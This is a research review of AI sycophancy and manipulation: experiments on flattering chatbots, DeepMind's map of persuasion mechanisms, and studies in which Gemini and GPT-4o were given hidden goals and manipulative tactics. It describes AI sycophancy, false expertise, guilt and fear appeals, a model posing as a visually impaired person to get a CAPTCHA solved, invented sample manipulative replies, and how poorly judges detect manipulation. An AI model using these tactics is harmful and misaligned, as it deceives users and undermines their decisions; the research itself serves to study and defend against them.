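Conlon and Schwardmann provide the strongest evidence against the view that sycophantic AI generally makes people more extreme. They gave 1,510 Americans ten decisions each from a set of thirty. In one, participants had $3 and could send some of it to a stranger. Others involved investing, estimating a tax bill or judging a policy. Participants first said which way they were leaning. They then either decided straight away or talked for about three minutes with an ordinary chatbot or one instructed to help them feel confident in their leaning.

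The ordinary chatbot brought people who leaned towards sending a lot and people who leaned towards sending little closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations on average across the tasks. It did so even though it was measurably sycophantic, raising considerations on the user's side far more often than those on the other side. Of the 249 researchers Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82% expected the two groups to end up further apart, as they should if flattery pushes people further the way they already lean.

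More sycophancy weakened this effect, but even the chatbot instructed to be more sycophantic did not drive people significantly further apart than having no conversation.

The likely reason is that the chatbot also told people things they did not know. In tasks with a correct answer, the ordinary version improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations. Choices converged more when the chatbot stated more facts and gave a larger share of opposing arguments. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that users expect some flattery and allow for it. People who used AI at least weekly converged more than less frequent users, which is consistent with users learning to discount praise.

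These decisions differ from a quarrel because few people have much pride at stake in dividing an imaginary budget, and a chatbot can supply the relevant arithmetic. In a quarrel, the chatbot has only the user's account, so it can add little except a judgement, and a judgement that is always favourable gives the user almost no information. Sycophancy can also do harm in tasks with correct answers. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) cites an experiment in which sycophantic help made it harder for people to correct their misconceptions in a technical task.

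### Why agreement persuades

Sycophancy can change minds without offering a new argument because people reasonably treat agreement as evidence. Suppose someone is 60% sure they were right in a dispute and asks a frank friend, who would take their side 80% of the time if they were right and 40% of the time if they were wrong. Agreement is twice as likely if they were right, so it doubles the odds from 1.5 to 3 and raises their confidence to 75%.

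If they ask a chatbot that would agree nine times in ten whether or not they are right, its agreement is no evidence that they are right, and they should still be 60% sure. If they mistake the chatbot for a frank friend, they will reason correctly from that mistake and become 75% sure, then 86% sure after a second chatbot of the same kind agrees.

If this account is right, people who think a chatbot is objective should be more affected by its agreement. Cheng and colleagues found this in their second experiment, though they measured how objective people thought the chatbot was and did not vary this perception at random.

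Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, argue that someone who sees only examples that fit their current idea will become more confident without getting any closer to the truth. They tested this on 557 people with a version of a classic puzzle in which players try to discover the rule behind a series of numbers. A player who sees 2, 4, 6 may guess that the rule is "rising even numbers". More examples like 8, 10, 12 fit that guess, but they also fit "any rising numbers". An unmodified chatbot did about as much harm in this task as one instructed to be sycophantic.

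Sycophantic AI also gives people fewer reasons to doubt themselves. In the *Science* experiments, sycophantic responses were less likely to mention the other person's point of view. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues had 592 people discuss a personal problem with a sycophantic or neutral AI and then imagine raising it with someone close to them. After the sycophantic AI, people felt more strongly that they had already talked about the problem enough (by 0.26 standard deviations) and expected to need more effort to make that person understand (by 0.18 standard deviations). Someone who feels this way may never talk to a friend who would have disagreed.

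Finally, agreement builds trust, which could make a model's later claims more persuasive. People trusted sycophantic models more in the *Science* experiments, and in the work on conspiracy theories, people who trusted AI more were easier to persuade in either direction. None of these experiments had a model flatter people first and then mislead them, so the combined effect remains a plausible guess.

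If people were simply mistaken about the source, a warning should help. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, with 2,610 people who discussed a real conflict with a sycophantic chatbot. Some saw a banner throughout the conversation saying the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. For others, the banner added that this can harm relationships and well-being.

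Both banners lowered trust in the chatbot by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations. Neither measurably changed how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends, though the estimates are compatible with a small reduction in how right people felt, of up to about 0.2 standard deviations. People also felt just as understood and cared for with the banners as without them. The researchers suggest that sycophancy may work through these feelings, which a warning does not change.

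That would mean some of the influence bypasses people's reasoning. But the banners reduced the chatbot's perceived objectivity by only 0.11 standard deviations, so this was a weak test of what happens when people stop regarding it as neutral. A general warning also doesn't help people work out whether they were wrong this time, which is what they care about.

Whether such influence is manipulative depends on more than its tone. Under El-Sayed and colleagues' definition, approving of a forged signature is plausibly manipulative, but praising someone's question before giving a useful correction is not.

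### The commercial incentive

Cheng and colleagues think market forces are unlikely to solve the problem of sycophancy. Companies adjust models to satisfy users, and users give higher ratings to a model that takes their side and are more willing to use it again. In the GPT-4o update, for example, the company gave more weight to users' favourable reactions than to expert testers' doubts.

Letting users choose a chatbot's personality, as OpenAI proposed, may not help much. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues let 500 people try a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI without labels, and 54.6% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who chose it tended to say it understood them best, but were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice.

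But people seem to want only so much flattery. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, participants found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one, and were slightly less willing to use it again. OpenAI withdrew its update within days because users noticed and disliked it. Companies have other reasons for restraint, including lawsuits over harm to users. Market pressure may therefore discourage absurd flattery but do little to prevent a subtle bias toward the user's side.

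This quieter kind of sycophancy is also harder for users to detect, so most of the researchers want developers to address it. Cheng and colleagues want regulators to consider requiring sycophancy audits before release, and developers to train models for long-term benefit as well as immediate satisfaction. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues suggest that a model could present several perspectives, or ask questions before giving a verdict. When a user describes a quarrel, asking what the other person would say might give the chatbot some of the information it lacks. Training can also reduce sycophancy, but a developer that judges the result only by users' ratings may conclude that it has made the model worse.

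## Google DeepMind's map of persuasion mechanisms

In April 2024, a year before the GPT-4o update, El-Sayed and colleagues included sycophancy in their map of 37 features that could help a language model persuade people. They proposed that developers look for these features and reduce the harmful ones, for example through training, in addition to restricting what models may write about.

The authors, most of whom worked at Google, built the map by reviewing research from several fields and holding workshops with academics from disciplines including philosophy, linguistics, neuroscience and economics. They kept only mechanisms with clear links to persuasion in that research, and they call the result a starting point.

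### Harm from the process and harm from the outcome

At the time, AI companies mostly tried to prevent outcome harm. For instance, their policies barred content that might encourage self-harm, regardless of how it persuaded. El-Sayed and colleagues think this works well in clear-cut cases but less well for ordinary advice, which can help one person and harm another. If a chatbot persuades two people to track their calories, one may reach a healthy weight while the other, who was already underweight, loses more weight. A reviewer who sees only the chatbot's words cannot tell which will happen.

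Process harm depends less on the person's circumstances. On this account, manipulation always damages the way someone decides, even if the decision turns out well, and rational persuasion never does. But rational persuasion has to use reasons the person can understand, so arguing in technical terms they cannot follow is manipulation disguised as rational persuasion. One could say the same of claims that arrive too fast to check, as in the British experiments, though the authors do not discuss speed.

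The paper lists eight types of outcome harm: economic, physical, environmental, psychological, sociocultural, political, privacy and autonomy harm. In one example, a mental health chatbot persuades an anxious user to spend less time in public to reduce their anxiety attacks. The user eventually quits their job and gets into financial difficulty.

### The six mechanisms

The map sorts the 37 features under six mechanisms. The invented examples in this table all show a chatbot trying to sell someone a gym membership.

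| Mechanism | Model features | What the chatbot might write |
|---|---|---|
| Trust and rapport | Politeness, shared interests, mirroring, flattery, sycophancy, talk of a relationship with the user | "You're right about treadmills. You know more about training than most people." |
| Anthropomorphism | Saying "I", a human name or role, simulated feelings, tone of voice, human appearance, gaze, facial expression, touch, gesture | "I felt so proud when you told me about your first run." |
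| Personalisation | Remembering the user, using identifying details, adapting to preferences, views, personality or mood | "You said your knee hurts when you run, and this gym has a pool." |
| Deception and lack of transparency | Believable answers regardless of context, realistic synthetic content without a label, false identity, false expertise | "As a physiotherapist, I'd recommend this gym for your knee." |
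| Manipulative strategies | Social pressure, fear or guilt, gaslighting, setting groups against each other, scapegoating, threats, empty promises | "Your friends are all getting fitter, and they'll notice if you don't." |
| Alteration of the choice environment | Anchoring, defaults, decoys, framing, cherry-picking | "If you pay monthly, you'll lose £120 a year." |

Trust and rapport make people more willing to agree, whether the argument is good or bad. In a 1997 experiment by Fogg and Nass, people who received praise or flattery from a computer thought better of the interaction under some conditions. El-Sayed and colleagues see some risk in rapport even when the argument is sound, because a model that seems fond of the user falsely implies that it has feelings.

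Anthropomorphism means attributing human traits to something that isn't human. The paper cites research by Tam suggesting it works especially well on people who are looking for social connection. Six of its nine features need a voice, a face or a body, so only three apply to written chat.

Personalisation can make an argument better. A pool is a real advantage for someone with a sore knee, and a chatbot that ignored the knee would give worse advice. But the same knowledge about a user can also help a model choose manipulative tactics, such as frightening someone who is anxious.

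The category of deception covers more than deliberate lies. It includes false expertise, such as claiming to be a physiotherapist or the confident tone in which models sometimes express nonsense. The authors also mention a case reported by OpenAI in which a language model pretended to be a visually impaired human to get a person to solve a CAPTCHA for it, a puzzle that websites use to keep programs out.

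Manipulative strategies put pressure on people through their emotions or social ties. Gaslighting, for example, means trying to destabilise someone's sense of reality. Such pressure can rely on true statements, such as telling a user that their friends are getting fitter when they are. It doesn't always work. According to research the paper cites, guilt tends to make people agree, while anger sometimes makes them argue back.

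The choice environment is the way a text presents the options. The chatbot could have written that paying annually saves £120, but people tend to weigh a loss more heavily than an equal gain, so describing the £120 as a loss is likely to be more persuasive. Anchoring uses an initial figure or suggestion to influence later judgements, and a decoy is an unattractive extra option that makes another look better. The chatbot would be cherry-picking if it mentioned the pool but not that it is closed until autumn. A chatbot has to present options in some order and some wording, so nobody can remove this mechanism entirely.

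These six headings mix states of the reader, such as trust, with things a model does, such as deception. The paper first defines mechanisms as psychological processes but later uses the word for a model's own "functionalities and attributes". Explaining how a deceptive sentence changes a reader's mind still requires naming the psychological process. In the gym example, the model falsely claims to be a physiotherapist, and the process is deference to expertise.

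### The ranking by risk

El-Sayed and colleagues rank the mechanisms to help developers decide which to tackle first:

- higher risk: deception and lack of transparency, manipulative strategies;
- intermediate risk: anthropomorphism, trust and rapport, alteration of the choice environment;
- lower risk: personalisation.

The ranking reflects how likely each mechanism is to cause process harm, whatever the context. Deception ranks highest because, the authors write, it always bypasses a person's rational decision-making. The experiments on conspiracy theories suggest a different reason to rank it highest, since invented evidence can mislead even people who reason about it.

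Personalisation comes at the bottom because it need not impair someone's decision-making. A chatbot that recommends trains might stress speed to someone in a hurry and low emissions to someone worried about the climate, giving each a relevant reason. The outcome can still be bad, since a traveller who cares only about speed may choose a private jet.

The low rank does not mean that personalisation is ineffective. That is a separate question, and the evidence on it conflicts. Personalisation added little to persuasion in the British experiments, but Matz and colleagues, whose work Akbulut and colleagues summarise, found that messages tailored to people's psychological profiles were significantly more persuasive than untailored ones. Part of the disagreement may come from different definitions of personalisation.

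The ranking also does not account for how often a feature occurs. Sycophancy is an intermediate risk on the map, but it is common, so a developer might reasonably deal with it before a worse feature that rarely appears.

Google DeepMind's map puts cherry-picking under the choice environment, an intermediate risk. There is a good case for ranking it alongside deception, because the shopping scenarios of Liang and colleagues suggest that it can mislead as thoroughly as a lie. The DeepMind authors say that their ordering "is not an exact science" and invite others to contest it.

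### Five reasons for targeting the process

El-Sayed and colleagues give five reasons for concentrating on process harm, and the evidence supports some of them better than others.

One is the nature of the interaction, since a chatbot can adjust its approach after every message and influence someone over a long period in steps too small to notice. The British experiments give this some support, since conversations were at first more persuasive than written messages. But slow influence is also hard for process checks to detect, because a program that looks for guilt-tripping or threats in one reply at a time will miss trust that builds up over weeks.

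The Google DeepMind researchers also claim that people agree more about manipulation being wrong than about which outcomes are harmful. That is probably true of gaslighting, but it is less true further down the ranking, because people who condemn manipulation may have different things in mind. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (Klenk, 2024) shows that even the popular definition of manipulation as hidden influence is ambiguous, since the hidden element could be the intended result, the psychological trick or the way the text was produced. If it is the way the text was produced, any unlabelled AI-generated text would be manipulative. Some outcomes, such as a suicide, are also at least as uncontroversially bad as any process.

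The strongest reason is that developers can inspect a model's output before release, whereas what happens to users afterwards depends on many things that developers don't control or see. Akbulut and colleagues, a team that includes El-Sayed, have since put this into practice by using a language model to look for eight manipulative cues in transcripts. These include guilt, fear and social pressure, but not flattery, simulated feelings or cherry-picking. Some features are harder to detect than others. To notice cherry-picking, for instance, one has to know what the model left out.

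El-Sayed and colleagues also expect reducing process harm to prevent outcome harm, because people whose biases have been exploited are more likely to choose badly. This is plausible for deception, since people with false information will often make worse decisions, but it is doubtful as a general rule. Guilt may push a parent into buying a useful carbon monoxide alarm, and Akbulut and colleagues found that a model's use of manipulative cues did not consistently predict whether it changed people's beliefs or behaviour. Removing every manipulative sentence would also not help the underweight person who tracks calories for what seem to be good reasons.

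The Google DeepMind paper also argues that companies had neglected process harm. This was fair in 2024 but is less so now. Google added "harmful manipulation" to its framework for severe AI risks in September 2025, according to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025), and said it had developed tests with human participants. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy. Some of the neglect remains. Google's definition covers only models that could "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes situations, so it would rarely apply to everyday flattery.

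### One reply, judged by the map and by a content policy

Suppose someone tells the assistant in a health app that they don't feel like recording their meals today, and it replies:

> I'm so proud of how far you've come. Writing meals down makes it easier to notice the snacks you forget. I saw last night's takeaway, and you should be ashamed of ordering it. As a dietitian, I guarantee you'll lose five kilos by June if you record everything. Everyone else on your plan has already recorded their meals today.

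The remark about shame comes from Klenk, who imagines a health assistant that has access to the user's recent purchases. The map gives the following classification:

| Part of the reply | Model feature | Mechanism | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pride in the user's progress | Simulated feelings, praise | Anthropomorphism, trust and rapport | Intermediate |
| Writing meals down reveals forgotten snacks | None, since this is a relevant reason | None | None |
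| Last night's takeaway | Retained information about the user | Personalisation | Lower |
| The user should be ashamed | Stimulation of negative emotions | Manipulative strategies | Higher |
| "As a dietitian" | False expertise | Deception | Higher |
| "I guarantee" | Unsubstantiated guarantee | Manipulative strategies | Higher |
| Everyone else has done it | Social pressure, and deception if untrue | Manipulative strategies, deception | Higher |

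A developer could use this to keep the second sentence and remove most of the rest. The advice would stay the same.

By contrast, the reply would probably pass under a policy that bars content encouraging self-harm or disordered eating, because that policy concerns the advice and its likely effect, and keeping a record of meals is ordinary advice. A stricter policy might also forbid the false claim to be a dietitian, but the reply could still use shame and social pressure.

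The verdict changes if the user has told the assistant that they are severely underweight. Encouraging them to lose five kilos is then dangerous, and just as dangerous in a polite reply that gives only accurate reasons. The table compares the manipulative reply with a plain one that gives the same advice and target.

| | User who would benefit from losing weight | User known to be underweight |
|---|---|---|
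| Plain reply | Acceptable on both | Content policy objects |
| Manipulative reply | Map objects | Both object |

Each approach misses a case the other catches, so neither can replace the other. El-Sayed and colleagues present theirs as a complement to existing policies. King (2026), in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, says that Google's research on general manipulation does not cover dangerous topics such as terrorism, which the company tests separately.

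### What the map blurs and what it leaves out

The sample reply is easy to classify because each trick has its own clause. El-Sayed and colleagues admit that rational persuasion and manipulation are hard to separate in practice. A chatbot may choose an example that is both relevant and frightening. An accurate warning about an untreated illness ought to worry the patient, and the authors accept that good reasoning takes relevant emotions into account. Fear alone therefore doesn't show that a warning is manipulative. One also has to ask whether the danger is real and whether the text exaggerates it.

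Some influence involves no identifiable trick. In *Exploring the "Banality" of Deception in Generative AI*, Narwane, Gunawan and Kollnig (2026) argue that deception is moving into default settings, automated suggestions and ordinary conversation, where it is harder to distinguish from help. The map includes defaults, but it also lists politeness and the word "I". Almost every chatbot reply has at least one of these features, so finding one is weak evidence that the reply manipulates anyone. Klenk warns that a very broad conception of manipulation can overload designers with requirements, as would happen if developers treated everything on the map as a fault.

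Much of the evidence behind the map comes from research on people, robots and older computers. The paper cites a study of a virtual agent that mimics its user as evidence for mirroring, a robot that moves its arms for gesture, and computer-tailored advice on eating fat, fruit and vegetables for personalisation. These findings may not apply to written conversations with a language model. The paper presents the effect of shared interests only as a hypothesis.

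Later experiments give less support than expected to the idea that anthropomorphism and warmth make chatbots more persuasive. Neither a warm tone nor a human label made sycophantic replies more influential, and the slowed-down AI in the British debate experiment seemed more human but persuaded less. These experiments don't rule out an effect on lonely people or over months of use.

The map's largest omission is information density, which was closely associated with persuasion in the British experiments. The features listed under deception cover false claims and a false air of expertise, but not the effect of facing a large number of claims. The experiments began eight months after the paper appeared, so their findings weren't available when it was written.

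Information density could belong on a map of harmful persuasion, even though giving people facts is rational persuasion. The map already includes personalisation, which is also harmless in itself but makes other mechanisms more effective. A large number of claims can work in a similar way, by hiding false claims among true ones. Akbulut and colleagues mention the British finding in their review of earlier research, but they do not include a high number of claims among their eight manipulative cues.

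### Incentives, intent, covertness and harm

Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, approach the problem from the other end. Where the map starts with the text, they start with the system that produces it and ask about four aspects:

- Incentives: whether training rewards the system for changing people's behaviour, beliefs or preferences.
- Intent: whether one can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour will affect some objective.
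- Covertness: how far the person is unaware of the way the system is trying to change them.
- Harm: on one definition, whether the person would have been better off overall without the system's action.

Researchers can look for an incentive to manipulate by drawing a diagram of causes and effects in training. The incentive exists if a path leads from the system's outputs to its reward through the user's mind. In ChatGPT's case, a flattering reply pleases the user, who presses the thumbs-up button, which raises the reward. A system may never learn to exploit such an incentive, and it may manipulate people without one by imitating manipulative passages in novels or on the internet.

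Intent is harder to establish. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner propose treating an action as intended if the system performed it, could have done something else, and had no option that it expected to serve its goals better. To check this, researchers need to know the system's goals and how it represents the world, which they cannot directly observe in a language model. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests ways around the problem, such as attributing to the system the intentions of its designers or of the product. Another is to ask what effects were foreseeable, as courts do in negligence cases. A company could then be responsible for an app that shames its users even if the model intends nothing.

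Carroll and colleagues think manipulation probably has to be covert. In their view, someone who knows about the influence and assents to it has been persuaded, and someone who knows but does not assent has been coerced. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023) draw on this framework in *Strengthening the EU AI Act* but point out that guilt trips can manipulate people openly. The health assistant's remark about shame is an example. The user can see exactly how it puts pressure on them but is free to ignore it, so "coercion" seems too strong a word.

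Measuring harm requires judging what would have happened without the AI and whether the change was for the worse. People change their minds without any help from AI, often for good reasons. For the health app, whether the change was for the worse again depends on the user's weight.

The two approaches differ most over consent. Suppose the user had asked the app to be a harsh coach and shame them whenever they ordered a takeaway. Carroll and colleagues would call this persuasion, because the user knows about the influence and has agreed to it. It would also not meet the definition of manipulation in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, which requires an objective hidden from the user. On El-Sayed and colleagues' map, the shaming would still come under a high-risk mechanism. They acknowledge that people willingly seek persuasion, to lose weight for example, but their ranking does not account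 for this. It probably should, at least when the user has chosen the pressure and can stop it. However, consent would excuse only the shaming, and not a deception such as the app posing as a dietitian.

DeepMind's map is easier to use for checking a particular reply than the four aspects Carroll and colleagues describe. Only two of those aspects, covertness and harm, have much to do with the conversation itself, and a transcript alone may not be enough to judge either. When Carroll and colleagues wrote, nobody had applied their causal diagrams to language models.

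Google DeepMind's framework is more useful before the model has written anything. For the GPT-4o update, OpenAI could have spotted the risk by analyzing incentives when it decided to reward the model for pleasing its users, before testers had any replies to judge.

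## A test of manipulation with 10,101 participants

Google DeepMind's map lists tactics that could manipulate people, but it does not show how often a model uses them or whether they work. In March 2026, Akbulut and colleagues reported nine studies that tested both, using Google's Gemini 3 Pro and 10,101 participants. The studies covered public policy, finance and health in the United Kingdom, the United States and India.

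The researchers measured Gemini's propensity to use manipulative cues separately from its efficacy, which is how much it changed people's beliefs or actions compared with a control group. Propensity is a proxy for process harm, and efficacy is a proxy for outcome harm. If the two were correlated, a developer could predict a model's influence from its transcripts without testing it on people.

### Three conditions and three kinds of decision

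The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of three conditions:

- Told to manipulate: Gemini had a hidden goal, such as winning support for a policy, and instructions to use particular manipulative cues.
- Goal only: Gemini had a hidden goal but no instruction to use the cues. Its instructions told it not to invent misinformation or deceive the participant.
- Cards: the participant read six one-sided information cards and did not talk to an AI.

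Conversations lasted at least five rounds. In the policy studies, participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they supported a proposal, such as allowing British police to use live facial recognition in public. Afterwards they could sign a petition and donate part of a £3 bonus to a campaign group. The petition and the group always supported the participant's final position.

In the finance studies, participants divided an imaginary £1,000 between a stable fund and a risky one. They could then ask to see a financial adviser. They could also invest a £1 bonus in their chosen strategy, believing that a replay of past markets might double or halve it. In the health studies, participants compared two supplements, one more effective but riskier than the other. They could ask to consult a health adviser or give up part of their bonus for a trial supply. The researchers had invented the campaign groups,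 funds and supplements, and told participants so at the end.

The study measured changes in belief in two ways. A belief "flipped" if someone started on the opposite side of 50 from the goal and finished on the same side. It was "strengthened" if they started at 50 or on the goal's side and moved at least half of the remaining distance to that end of the scale, so someone who started at 60 had to reach 80. These cut-offs make the results easy to count, but they count a move from 49 to 51 as a flip and leave out a move from 60 to 79.

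### Counting manipulative cues

The researchers looked for eight cues: appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, maligning other groups ("othering"), casting doubt on the people and institutions around the user, casting doubt on the user's own perception, false promises, social pressure, and false urgency or scarcity. An appeal to fear counted only if it exaggerated a real danger or invented one. A second language model read every reply from the policy conversations and decided which cues it contained.

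Akbulut and colleagues checked the judge against people. It was right 94.8% of the time on clear examples labelled by professors who study manipulation and influence. They also tested it on harder examples, taken from replies that an earlier version of the judge had flagged. Its accuracy on these was only 57.3% when measured against two human readers, who confirmed 69.9% of the cues it reported. Experts who reviewed a few of the hard cases agreed with the judge only slightly more than chance (0.15, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Their agreement with the lay readers was slightly below chance (−0.05).

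Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, found that how well a model detects manipulative sales replies depends on the information it has. They gave 15 models a commercial goal, such as getting an airline customer to take a $150 voucher instead of a $420 refund. They looked for replies that used circumstances the customer had disclosed, such as being short of money, to push that goal. Two language models that were given the goal and examined each reply sentence by sentence matched the human labels 96% of the time in cases where the human annotators agreed with each other. Among other models that had neither the goal nor any training for the task, the best averaged 62% at telling such replies from ordinary sales talk, where guessing would score 50%. Smaller programs trained on labelled replies reached 79%.

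Gemini used at least one of the eight cues in 30.3% of its replies when told to manipulate and in 8.8% when given only the goal. The gap between these figures is more trustworthy than the figures themselves because the judge had trouble with borderline cases. The judge seems to raise few false alarms on neutral text, since it found cues in 1.9% of replies in simulated conversations where the model only had to help someone decide.

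A rate per reply understates how often users encounter a cue. If cues occurred independently, at least one would appear in 37% of five-reply conversations with the goal-only model (1 − 0.912⁵) and in 84% of those with the model told to manipulate. Cues probably cluster in some conversations, which would lower both figures.

With simulated users, the rates rose to 64.5% and 22.3%. Benchmarks such as *CogManip*, which scored 13 models on 13,000 simulated conversations, may therefore not show how often models manipulate real people. Akbulut and colleagues also scored propensity only for public policy, so their rates may not apply to other subjects. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026) reports that models that rank as more manipulative on one task do not rank that way on others.

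### How many people changed their minds

The following percentages come from the paper's counts of participants. The belief rows include only people who could show that kind of change.

| Outcome | Cards | Goal only | Told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: belief strengthened | 47% | 55% | 56% |
| Policy: belief flipped | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Policy: signed petition | 34% | 39% | 40% |
| Policy: donated | 12% | 15% | 15% |
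| Finance: belief strengthened | 17% | 42% | 49% |
| Finance: belief flipped | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Finance: asked for an adviser | 17% | 19% | 20% |
| Finance: invested bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Health: belief strengthened | 58% | 50% | 59% |
| Health: belief flipped | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Health: asked for an adviser | 20% | 21% | 21% |
| Health: paid for a trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |

Akbulut and colleagues report these effects as odds ratios. The largest is for strengthened beliefs in finance. Among people who talked to the model told to manipulate, 316 strengthened their belief and 328 did not. Among those who read the cards, 99 did and 489 did not.

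- odds with the model: 316 ÷ 328 = 0.9634
- odds with the cards: 99 ÷ 489 = 0.2025
- odds ratio: 0.9634 ÷ 0.2025 = 4.76

The share of people who strengthened their belief rose from 17% to 49%, which is slightly less than three times as many. The odds ratio is higher, at 4.76 (95% confidence interval 3.65 to 6.21), because it compares odds rather than shares.

Most of this increase occurred without an instruction to manipulate. The goal-only model raised the share by 25 percentage points over the cards, and the instruction added another 7.

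Both versions of Gemini also did significantly better than the cards at changing beliefs about policy, getting petitions signed, flipping beliefs in finance and getting people to invest their bonus. The increase in donations could be due to chance. In finance, the measure of investment seems to include anyone who invested the bonus, even if they preferred the fund Gemini had argued against. The increase in investment may therefore show that the conversation made people more confident in whatever strategy they had.

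Telling Gemini to manipulate made a significant difference in only three of the 12 rows: strengthened beliefs in finance and both kinds of belief change in health. Akbulut and colleagues conclude that using more cues does not necessarily make manipulation more successful. But Gemini had a larger effect in all 12 rows when told to manipulate, though for donations the difference was less than a tenth of a percentage point. The 12 results are not independent, because the same people appear in several rows, but the pattern is what one would expect if the instruction helped a little.

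Even then, the eight cues might not be the reason. The paper mentions a ban on deception only for the goal-only model, so the other version may have gained an advantage by making things up. The researchers also counted cues only in the policy conversations, where the two versions did not differ significantly on any outcome.

### Why finance and health came out differently

Akbulut and colleagues found Gemini most effective in finance and least effective in health. Much of this difference arose because the cards strengthened the beliefs of 58% of people in health but only 17% in finance, which left Gemini far more room to improve on them in finance. In absolute terms, Gemini strengthened beliefs more often in health (59%) than in finance (49%) when told to manipulate.

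The finance cards summarised analysts' views, while the health cards contained invented customer reviews, one headed "Out cold in 15 minutes!" Such reviews are persuasive, and the goal-only model strengthened significantly fewer beliefs than the health cards did. The model also performed worse in health than in finance. People found it more repetitive and less knowledgeable, and rated the goal-only version 2.7 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 3.9 in finance. The researchers suspect that safeguards on health topics made it stick closely to the information in its instructions.

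Results from India differed significantly from the British or American ones in 22 of 24 comparisons, while fewer than half of the comparisons between Britain and the United States showed a difference. Indian participants were more willing to donate to a cause or pay for a supplement, even though fewer of them strengthened their beliefs in the policy and health studies. But these comparisons combine all three conditions, including the cards, so they show only that the groups differed in how readily they changed their minds or acted. That could happen even if AI influenced them all equally. The policies and funds also differed between countries. The results are a good reason not to assume that a test in one country applies elsewhere, but they don't establish that AI manipulates people more effectively in India.

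### Which cues went with a change of mind

In the policy conversations, appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less belief change, while othering and casting doubt on the user's surroundings were associated with more. No cue was significantly associated with signing or donating.

Fear and guilt were among the three most common cues, so Gemini may often have chosen tactics that put people off. Or it may have turned to fear and guilt when someone was already resisting, in which case the resistance caused the cues. Similarly, a person who already distrusts the news may lead the model to cast doubt on it, and then agree with the model. The researchers did not assign individual cues at random, so they cannot tell these explanations apart.

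*When LLMs Manipulate* (2026) describes a controlled study of manipulative framing with 120 people. Appeals to authority, which are not among the eight cues, had the strongest effect, and people recovered from them most slowly. In Moore and colleagues' transcripts, however, appeals to authority were associated with less persuasion. The new study is small, but the conflict shows that it is risky to infer a tactic's power from conversations in which a model happened to use it.

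Other evidence supports measuring propensity and efficacy separately. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) had 1,035 people ask GPT-4o for everyday advice, for example on investing or loneliness. In some conversations, the chatbot had a hidden aim, which could be harmful or beneficial. The researchers scored the conversations with four existing methods for detecting manipulation or judging persuasion. Of the nine scores these methods produced, only a general rating of persuasiveness was significantly correlated with how far participants' beliefs moved, and only weakly (0.14). Scores for truthfulness, deception and manipulative tactics had correlations close to zero.

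The test measured the size of a change in belief but not its direction, which is a weakness. If a tactic won over half of its targets and drove the other half away, both would count as belief change. The test still shows that a program built to spot manipulative language can be a poor guide to that language's effect.

### A hidden goal with and without a list of tactics

*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared chatbots with one another instead of with cards. Its 233 participants considered either three purchases, such as a fitness tracker, or three emotional problems, such as a conflict with a close friend. Each purchase or problem had one good option and three harmful ones. For the tracker, the harmful options were a product that probably did not exist, one with features the buyer did not need, and one with a subscription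 that would eventually exceed the budget.

Participants rated the options, exchanged at least ten messages with a version of GPT-4o and then rated the options again. One version tried to help. Another had a hidden goal of steering participants to a particular harmful option. A third had the same goal and a list of psychological tactics, including charm, guilt trips and false urgency.

For purchases, people moved towards a harmful option in 61.4% of decisions with the hidden goal alone, 59.6% with the tactics added and 28.3% with the helpful chatbot. For emotional problems, the figures were 42.3%, 41.5% and 12.8%. The tactics therefore did not make harmful choices more common. Compared with the helpful chatbot, the effect on ratings of the option being promoted was larger with the tactics than without them for purchases (0.68 against 0.48 standard deviations), but smaller for emotional problems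 (0.34 against 0.56).

This agrees with the main result for Gemini, but neither study shows that manipulative tactics are useless. Sabour and colleagues had only about 39 people for each combination of chatbot and subject, too few to rule out a moderate benefit. Their "hidden goal" chatbot also received the participant's personality traits and instructions to consider the related vulnerabilities before choosing a strategy, so the experiment compared a model that devised its own tactics with one that also had a list of tactics.

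The list seems to have made the manipulation easier to notice. For purchases, 28.9% of people whose chatbot had the list mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, compared with 13.2% of those whose chatbot had only the goal and none of those with the helpful chatbot. Noticing tactics may weaken them. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, people who saw disclosures of the chatbot's tactics during the conversation moved 3.3 points towards its goal on a 100-point scale, compared with 15.3 points for those who did not.

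The eight cues counted for Gemini leave out flattery, so a model that manipulated people by making them feel good could receive a low propensity score. On emotional problems, GPT-4o chose this tactic from the list in 45.8% of its replies and guilt trips in 5.1%.

### What the efficacy figures measure

Akbulut and colleagues call their measure "persuasive efficacy" because it includes changes of mind produced by good arguments as well as by manipulation. A participant who moved money to the stable fund after learning something true about investment risk would count the same as one whom Gemini had frightened into it. The researchers suggest that the effect in finance was large because conversation let people engage more deeply with the technical details than the cards did. That would be at least partly rational persuasion, although Gemini presented only one side.

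The comparison with cards adds to the uncertainty, because a chatbot can answer questions and may provide more text than six cards contain. The British experiments found that both conversation and the number of claims were associated with persuasion, and this study held neither constant. Sabour and colleagues avoided the difference in conversation by giving their control group a chatbot too, but that chatbot was actively helpful. In the shopping scenarios, it moved people towards the best option in 31.7% of decisions, compared with about 5% for the manipulative versions, so some of the measured harm is the absence of good advice.

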